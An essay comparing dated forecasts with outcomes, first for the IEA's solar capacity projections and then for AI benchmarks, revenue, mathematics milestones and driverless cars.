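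It is fair to say that the forecasts for some inherited diseases were right about the medical benefit but expected it too soon. For common diseases, the claim that the benefit will come later is still a prediction, and nobody can show that it is wrong unless it has a new deadline.

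## Solar power: two decades of projections that were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published its *World Energy Outlook* every year since 1998, so its past projections of solar capacity can be checked against what was built. For about two decades these projections were too low, usually by a lot. In 2026 the error changed direction, at least for the year ahead, as solar analysts found that their forecasts had been too high.

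### How the agency builds an outlook

The IEA's staff start from the latest data on energy supply and demand, technology costs and policies. They make assumptions about population and economic growth, estimate how much electricity people will want, and use a model to work out which power stations would supply it. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that they repeat this for several scenarios, all with the same starting point.

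The newest edition came out in November 2026. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes its main scenarios:

- Current policies: governments keep the policies already in law and add nothing.
- Stated policies: governments also carry out plans that they have worked out firmly but not yet put into force. The agency doesn't assume that they will keep all their pledges.
- Net zero by 2050: the agency starts from a limit of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 and works backwards to what would have to happen.

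Researchers call the last kind of scenario normative, because it describes how to reach a goal. Until 2009 the agency's central scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies. In 2010 the agency replaced it with the New Policies Scenario, a predecessor of today's stated-policies scenario.

### What the outlooks projected

In the outlooks of 2002 to 2010, the agency projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015. The world added about 50 GW, so the projections were too low by a factor of 10 to 50. Even the highest projection was less than the roughly 7 GW added in 2009, before the last of these outlooks appeared.

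In a 2025 paper, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked the International Energy Agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, and they summarised the results in pv magazine. The agency had projected total world energy demand well, but its projections for renewable electricity, especially solar, were far too low. Even its most ambitious projections had this error. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 and then decline, but the world installed about that much in 2025.

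*Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) uses the same data to look at other energy sources. It describes the growth of world energy demand as steady and almost linear, apart from the financial crisis and the pandemic. That probably explains part of the agency's success, since a forecaster who adds the same amount every year will do well when growth is nearly linear, but solar additions were growing exponentially.

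### Flat additions

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the agency's error famous with a graph that he updated for several years. One line shows the solar capacity that the world actually added each year, and it curves steeply upwards. The projections of successive outlooks branch off from it, most of them nearly horizontal. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected that additions would stay at about that level. The 2017 and 2018 outlooks projected additions of roughly 100 GW a year for two decades.

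In 2010, for example, the world added about 17 GW of solar and had about 40 GW in total. The table shows what would have happened if additions had stayed at 17 GW a year.

| Year | Additions if flat | Actual additions | Error factor, too low | Total if additions flat | Actual total | Error factor, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17 GW | 50 GW | 3 | 125 GW | 230 GW | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 17 GW | 140 GW | 8 | 210 GW | 770 GW | 3.7 |
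| 2025 | 17 GW | 664 GW | 39 | 295 GW | 2,900 GW | 10 |

Additions grew at an average annual rate of

$g = \left(\dfrac{664}{17}\right)^{1/15} - 1 \approx 0.28$

or 28%, which means that they doubled about every three years. At that rate, a projection of flat additions is too low by a factor of $(1+g)^n$ after $n$ years. The factor is only 1.3 after one year, but 3.4 after five and 11.5 after ten. Anyone who compared a new outlook only with the following year's data would have found a modest error, and by then the agency had published another outlook with a corrected starting point. The method therefore never looked as bad in the short run as it was over a decade.

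Extending the past growth rate would also have given a poor forecast. Annual additions rose from about 0.3 GW in 2000 to 17 GW in 2010, or by about 50% a year. At that rate, additions would have reached more than 7,000 GW in 2025, which is too high by a factor of about 11. This error is smaller than the factor of 39 from assuming that additions would stay at their 2010 level. Forecasters in 2010 could not have known that additions would grow by 28% a year.

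### Scenarios and short-term forecasts

The IEA's standard reply is that its outlooks contain no forecasts. *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025) refers to the agency's main scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". This is a fair point about the early outlooks, because their central scenario assumed that governments would do nothing new, and governments did a great deal. China, for example, introduced a national guaranteed price for solar electricity in 2011 and soon became the largest market.

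But as Pielke points out, a scenario must be somewhat plausible to be useful. The assumption that governments would stop making energy policy was doubtful in 2002 and very hard to defend by 2009, when many had already been subsidising solar for years.

The IEA also publishes a separate five-year outlook for renewable energy, which it does call a forecast. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) compared the four editions from 2013 to 2016 and found the same pattern. The world had added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds in 2015. In the 2016 edition, the agency forecast that additions would fall to 148 GW that year, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018. They actually rose to about 165, 178 and 180 GW. The forecast for 2018 was too low by a factor of 1.4 after only two years, and the forecast for 2016 was too low even though the agency published it in October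 of that year.

By then the agency knew it had a problem with its forecasts. In 2015 it had added an "accelerated case" to its main forecast, and when journalists asked about flat growth in 2016, Paolo Frankl, the head of its renewables division, pointed to that case. The main forecast was that the world would add 825 GW of renewable capacity between 2016 and 2021. The accelerated case was 1,061 GW, provided governments improved grids, stabilised their policies and made finance cheaper. The world added about 1,200 GW, more than either case projected.

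These errors are much smaller than those in the outlooks of the 2000s, mostly because the horizon is shorter and the numbers include hydropower and wind. But scenario design can't explain them, since the agency was trying to predict what would happen.

### Why were the projections too low?

Critics have proposed several causes for the low projections. The agency's model isn't public, so outsiders can't change one assumption at a time and measure how much each contributed. They can still check some of the explanations against the published numbers.

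#### Policies that expire

A current-policies scenario assumes that subsidies expire on schedule, so projected solar additions drop when they do. Koomey measured this effect by comparing scenarios within the same outlook. Renewing the expiring policies nearly doubled projected annual additions in 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. The agency's most ambitious scenario at the time, which assumed much stronger climate policies, roughly doubled them again.

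Policy assumptions, such as expiring subsidies, explain some of the error but not nearly all of it. Even the most ambitious scenario in those outlooks, which assumed that governments would do everything needed to meet their climate goals, projected that the world would add roughly 200 GW in 2040. The world added about 244 GW in 2022.

A subtler version of this explanation works better. Koomey asks why, if policy caused the past growth, it wouldn't keep causing growth. One possible reason is that governments often wrote their policies as capacity targets. If a country promises to have a certain capacity by 2020 and is halfway there in 2015, a modeller who takes the promise literally will project steady or falling additions until 2020. But governments often treated their targets as minimums. China aimed for at least 105 GW of solar by 2020 and passed that in 2017.

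The agency seems to have learned this. China's new five-year plan calls for at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030, and the agency expects the country to exceed that target by almost 30%, according to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

#### Outdated costs

In 2016 Breyer told Evans that the agency's figures for the cost of building solar plants were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favours renewables, objected instead to the agency's assumption that the cost of a complete solar installation would fall by 4% a year. He expected it to keep falling by 5–10% a year. If he was right, the agency's projected cost after ten years would be 1.1 to 1.9 times the actual cost.

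An error of that size in projected cost, though small, could lead to a large error in projected capacity, because developers in a country may switch most of their orders to solar once it becomes slightly cheaper there than gas or coal. The cost error could also grow, because solar costs fall as cumulative production rises (a regularity called Wright's law), so a modeller who expects fewer panels to be made will also expect them to be more expensive.

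Koomey noticed that the projections didn't fit the agency's own numbers very well. Solar panel costs have fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding the projected 100 GW a year for twenty years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings, which would cut panel costs roughly in half. The agency was therefore projecting that people would buy no more panels per year at half the price.

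Total spending is another reason to doubt that additions would stay flat. BloombergNEF, a research firm that sells energy forecasts, described the market after 2011 as one in which people spent the same amount each year and installed more. If spending is constant and costs fall by 10% a year, additions grow by 11% a year. Flat additions would have required investors to spend less on solar every year, even as it became a better buy.

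#### Limits in the model

Wind and solar plants produce power only when the weather allows, so the grid needs other plants, storage or flexible customers to fill the gaps. Modellers often account for this by capping the share of wind and solar. Koomey suspects that the agency did this, and he has seen it elsewhere. He and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined how the US government's main energy model treated wind power. He recalls that they found three layers of arbitrary limits, which restricted wind power in the model even when they assumed a high carbon tax.

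Lopez, Keiner and Breyer think the agency's model includes only large batteries owned by power companies and leaves out those in homes and electric cars. With less storage, the model can accommodate less solar power.

A cap may well explain why the long-run projections levelled off so low, but it doesn't easily explain why projected additions went flat in the first year. Solar supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity until about 2014, too little for any grid limit to have stopped worldwide growth.

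#### Institutional caution

Governments use the outlooks to plan their energy supply. If they count on solar plants that nobody builds, they may run short of electricity, whereas an unexpected surplus of solar is a milder problem. The agency might therefore prefer to err on the low side. Breyer thought the agency was too conservative about future policy. He dismissed the idea that the market would shrink just as solar became the cheapest source of power in some regions, saying that "even my grandmother would not believe this".

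But Evans notes that many organisations besides the IEA also missed the growth of renewables. Jenny Chase, BloombergNEF's solar specialist, and her colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most solar analysts had seriously underestimated solar's growth for nearly two decades. BloombergNEF's customers pay for accuracy, and it has no duty to protect energy supplies, so an explanation that applies only to the IEA is not enough.

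Using outdated costs and treating policies as fixed quantities probably caused most of the error, since both affect a projection from its first year and both would have affected other forecasters. The evidence for this is fairly thin.

### What the agency over-predicted

The agency was less cautious about coal. Pielke points out that in its outlooks from 2006 to 2008, it projected a massive increase in electricity from coal. China was then building coal plants rapidly, and the agency in effect assumed that boom would continue. By 2010 it had cut the projection substantially. Solar was also booming in those years, but the agency projected that solar's growth would stop.

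Nuclear power has fallen short of every normative scenario since 2010. These scenarios show what governments would have to do to reach a goal, so government inaction explains part of the gap. But solar grew faster than the scenarios required, even though the same governments failed to carry out the climate policies in them.

Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from a power station or factory and stores it underground, did even worse. In a 2009 roadmap, the agency called for 100 large projects by 2020. About 26 were operating that year, so the roadmap's figure was about four times the actual number.

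So the agency erred in both directions, depending on the technology. Factories make solar panels by the million, and a buyer can install ten or ten million of them. Nuclear stations and carbon-capture plants are large construction projects that depend on permits and local conditions, and builders have little chance to repeat and improve a design. The agency seems to have underestimated how much this difference mattered. Coal doesn't fit this explanation, though, and three or four technologies are too few to establish a rule.

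### Who came closer

In 2015 the Meister Consultants Group, an American firm, compared past renewable-energy projections with what had happened and found that those by the environmental organisation Greenpeace were the closest. Greenpeace had assumed that costs would fall as production grew and that governments would keep supporting renewables. Its projections were also normative scenarios, written to persuade governments. They were less accurate for plants that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight and make steam. Greenpeace expected tens of gigawatts of these by 2020, but the world had only about 6 GW. Greenpeace was optimistic about renewable energy in general, and its optimism was most justified for solar panels.

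Ray Kurzweil said in 2011 that solar power had been doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all of the world's energy needs. Eight doublings would take until 2027 and raise capacity from the 40 GW of 2010 to about 10,000 GW. The world will probably have around 3,500 GW at the end of 2026, so he was too high by a factor of about 3. The outlooks' method of holding annual additions flat would have given just over 300 GW from 2010, too low by a factor of 11, so Kurzweil was much closer on capacity. But his claim about the world's energy needs was far off, since solar still supplies less than a tenth of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

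Buckley made a more modest forecast in 2016, when he told Evans that the agency would have to raise its renewables forecast again the following year. It did, by 12%. He had noticed that the agency kept raising its forecasts, so he could predict another increase without a theory of how solar would spread.

### The record year and the contraction

By 2025 solar was no longer a small industry. SolarPower Europe, a trade association, counted 664 GW of additions that year, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). BloombergNEF counted 655 GW and the IEA 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The counts differ partly because some organisations measure what the panels can produce and others measure the smaller amount that the plant can feed into the grid. All three numbers are records, but growth in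 annual additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, by SolarPower Europe's count.

In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of global renewable capacity additions between 2025 and 2030 by 248 GW, or 5%, from a year earlier, according to Argus Media's *Global renewable power capacity to double by 2030* (2025). The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) attributed the cut mainly to policy changes in China and the United States. The US forecast fell by almost half, partly because federal tax credits were ending early. The agency expected annual solar additions to fall from almost 600 GW in 2025 to a little over 500 GW in 2026. Its 2025 outlook, published a month later, again projected flat additions, with solar growing by around 540 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual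 Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

Other forecasters were more hopeful about 2026, but not for long. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) lists BloombergNEF's successive forecasts for the year:

| Date of forecast | World additions in 2026 | China's additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW |
| August 2026 | 649 GW | about 311 GW |
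| October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW |
| 30 November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW |

If the latest number is right, additions will fall by 15% from 2025, and the December 2025 forecast was too high by a factor of 1.17. SolarPower Europe's forecast of 612 GW for 2026 would be too high by a factor of 1.1.

The IEA's forecast may be the best of them. Its count for 2025 was about 8% below BloombergNEF's. If the same gap applies to 2026, the 556 GW would be about 515 GW by the IEA's count, very close to what the agency forecast in October 2025. In his 2016 article, Evans conceded that the agency's forecasts of flat growth might one day come true, since exponential growth eventually ends.

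Most of the fall comes from China, which installed more than half of the world's solar capacity in 2025. Until June of that year, Chinese developers received a guaranteed price for their electricity. Now they must compete in auctions and sell on the open market, and the midday price has collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar. The big state-owned developers typically want a return of 6.5% and others want 8%, so they are postponing projects that no longer meet those targets. China's solar additions fell by almost 55% in the first nine months of 2026, Kizhakedath reports. That somewhat overstates the change, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the rules changed, which inflated the figures for early 2025.

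### Has the bias ended?

The agency published its next forecast, *Renewables 2026*, in early November. It expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2025, which looks like the agency's old habit of projecting flat annual additions. The agency also lowered its forecast for renewables in China by 116 GW. Joule Post reports this as a 5% cut and Kizhakedath as a 13% cut. The 5% figure must be about right, since the agency still expects China to add some 2,500 GW by 2031.

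However, this forecast projects that additions will recover after a contraction, not stay flat at their latest level. If additions are about 515 GW in 2026 by the agency's count, they will have to average more than 600 GW over the following five years to reach 3,600 GW, which is equivalent to growth of about 6% a year. The agency's earlier forecasts, made while additions were booming, projected that growth would stop.

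Solar's situation has probably changed. When the agency projected flat additions in 2010, solar supplied a fraction of a percent of the world's electricity, and no limit on its growth was in sight. It now supplies more than 8%. All the panels in a region produce most of their power at the same time of day, so each new plant lowers the price that the others receive. Chase and her colleagues see this in several major markets, where grid operators increasingly have to turn plants off and governments respond by slowing construction. They call it "uncharted territory" and have cut their forecast for 2030 by more than 200 GW since mid-2025. Some places now have the kind of grid limits that critics accused modellers of inventing, although these limits appeared at a far higher level of solar power than the models allowed.

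One bad year is weak evidence of a ceiling, though. In 2018 China cut its solar subsidies without warning and its additions fell. Forecasters disagree about whether world additions fell too. SolarPower Europe calls 2026 the first contraction in over twenty years, while the consultancy GlobalData calls it the first since 2018 in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). Either way, the world added about six times as much in 2025 as in 2018. A forecaster who had taken the 2018 pause for saturation would have made the same mistake as someone who fitted a curve to American mobile phone subscriptions in 1992. GlobalData expects growth to resume in 2027. SolarPower Europe says the slowdown isn't structural, but it has an interest in saying so, and it has lowered its projection of total capacity in 2030 from 7,100 to 6,600 GW.

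The critics' forecasts may now prove wrong too. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected annual additions worldwide to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. Reaching 1,000 GW by 2030 from 556 GW in 2026 would take growth of about 16% a year.

The agency's one-year forecasts have stopped being too low, at least for now, but its older long-range forecasts are still proving far too low. Even in 2026, a poor year, the world will install more than five times the roughly 100 GW that the agency projected in 2017 and 2018. Its latest forecast can't be scored until 2031, but the possible errors are smaller than they used to be. The forecast will be too low by a factor of only 1.1 if additions grow by 10% a year from 2026, and by a factor of 1.7 if they somehow return to growing by 28% a year.

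## Artificial intelligence: how dated forecasts have turned out

The International Energy Agency has projected the same quantity for decades, so its solar record fits on one graph. Forecasts about AI are harder to compare because they cover different things, including test scores, revenue, mathematical proofs and driverless taxis. Most of the carefully scored forecasts are recent and looked only a few years ahead. They usually underestimated AI models' performance on tests and in mathematics, and AI companies' revenue. People were far too optimistic about driverless cars, and several company leaders were too optimistic about AI in general.

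### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that the institute ran with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

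Three of those questions asked how AI models would score on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

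| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such event doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong. Four unlikely outcomes look much worse. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the outcomes were not independent and are probably better counted as one or two big surprises than as four.

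The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, too low by a factor of 1.7, and the experts' was $3.50, too low by a factor of 2.1. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, 32 times as much, and the experts 600,000 tonnes, 60 times as much.

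So the participants weren't pessimistic about new technology in general. On all six questions the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about their own fields rather than from knowing more about language models.

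Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast the AI questions, so its good overall result is weak evidence about AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend.

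### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers in a separate survey that summer also expected slow progress. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, had first surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, asking when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The median date for AI to write a high school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right. The researchers had also expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it still hadn't by 2023.

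Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. When Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none had arrived later. But every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because grading forecasts long before they fall due can reveal only those that were too pessimistic.

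The odds the 2022 panel gave are better evidence against it. For eight of the nine milestones, the researchers had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. If the panel's odds had been realistic, only about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to come that early. Some milestones had already been met before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

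The 2016 panel may also have been a bit lucky. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked instead about machines doing every occupation, it was 2138. People whose answers move by 77 years with the wording probably don't have a precise model of AI progress. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved back by three years, even as AI improved quickly.

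### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 people who answered were unusually bullish. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

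| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

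These are good forecasts, although the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Comparing the forecast gain with the actual gain is more informative here than an error factor, because scores can't pass 100% and the ratio of outcome to forecast shrinks as both approach that limit. The respondents expected 57% of the actual improvement on Cybench and 74% on OSWorld.

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, 275 answered after that announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those 275 had to predict a rise of about 17 points, rather than 39 from the earlier score. The o3 announcement also raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. From there, a forecast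 of 88% implies a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9.

The respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after only one year. By comparison, the error in the 1980 forecast of American mobile phone users grew by the equivalent of 27% a year.

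Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even that forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.6.

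They erred in the other direction on public opinion. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The forecast was 3.2 times the actual figure, though people who give round numbers for such a small percentage can easily be off by that much.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Many doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These questions are an imperfect test of capability forecasts, because OpenAI both built the models and decided on the ratings.

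The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the 2022 tournament's participants. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and models were already improving quickly by then. They were also a self-selected group of enthusiasts and worriers, but their views on when AI would surpass humans didn't affect their accuracy much. Respondents who expected this after 2030 did slightly better than the others, but the difference could be chance.

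### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show how fast they are improving. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may finish much faster. Its 80% time horizon would be shorter, because it has to succeed more often.

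Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026 she forecast how long the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and two doublings from five hours would give 20 hours. Recent progress might have been faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

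Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor. Steady growth towards her January median of 24 hours would have implied about seven hours at that point. She now guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, at least four times that median and far above the range she had thought likely.

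The 12-hour estimate alone would not have justified such a large revision. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even seven hours was compatible with the data. Cotra also based the revision on Opus 4.6's results on METR's longest tasks. It had solved 14 of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In addition, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), work that would take one person weeks or months, though she conceded that these projects were unusually well specified.

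Her January forecast is probably too low, but it may never get an exact score. She doubted that her colleagues could create enough long tasks to measure the best models through the end of 2026. She also questioned what a time horizon of several weeks would mean, since most projects of that length are collections of shorter tasks that people can divide among themselves.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

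In 2025 the institute that had run the 2022 tournament started a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

One of LEAP's questions concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

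It happened within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by one of its internal systems, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that under these equations a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the mathematics breaks down, in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed.

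Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after volunteers had run it through several independent checkers and confirmed that it proved the right statement.

LEAP's question has not formally resolved, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even the Navier–Stokes proof can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, and the experts' 10% will count as slightly too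 high. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The rules also make the experts' 20% for 2030 harder to interpret. The one earlier prize took more than seven years from publication to award. An expert who allowed three years for recognition was forecasting a proof by 2027, and 20% for that would have been more reasonable. It's unclear how many thought this way. Several cited the two-year wait as a reason for their low forecasts, but experts with low forecasts also often doubted that AI could do the mathematics. They wrote that such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

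Later forecasts confirm that people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. OpenAI's researchers were also surprised. They gave their system six open problems, and Noam Brown says in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), "We didn't expect it to solve any."

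The most accurate forecast came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and its academic partners were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A solution appeared after 20 months, but not from DeepMind. Experts with high forecasts often cited his statement. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, which was reasonable given how other company leaders' forecasts had turned out.

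Human mathematicians were also making progress, so 2026 might have been a remarkable year even without AI. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, people may argue over whether the AI's contribution to the Riemann proof meets another LEAP condition, that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

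Grace's surveys included a less demanding milestone, an AI that proves new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. OpenAI's system met that standard by September 2026. The first panel therefore expected a wait at least five times as long as the actual one, and the second panel expected one almost four times as long.

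LEAP's experts were also too cautious about programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, they predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, more than double the forecast for 2026. However, the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of them, and that earlier models had together solved three.

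### Driverless cars

Car makers and technology companies made the opposite mistake in the 2010s. They confidently announced dates for driverless cars, and nearly all the dates were too early.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will use driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
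| Ford, 2016: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals, carrying passengers by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down their driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in driverless cars within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service began in Austin in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car |

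The errors differ greatly in size. Brin forecast when a service would exist, and it took 1.6 times as long as he predicted. Zimmer and Musk forecast how widely people would use driverless cars, and they were off by factors of hundreds or more. In the last quarter of 2024, three years after Zimmer's deadline, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panel. A forecast of at least 50% for that quarter would still have been too high by a factor of at least 185.

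Waymo's service has since grown quickly, from about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 to more than 400,000 across six American metropolitan areas in early 2026. But driverless cars probably had less than 1% of the ride-hailing market at the start of 2026, and Waymo had only a few thousand cars.

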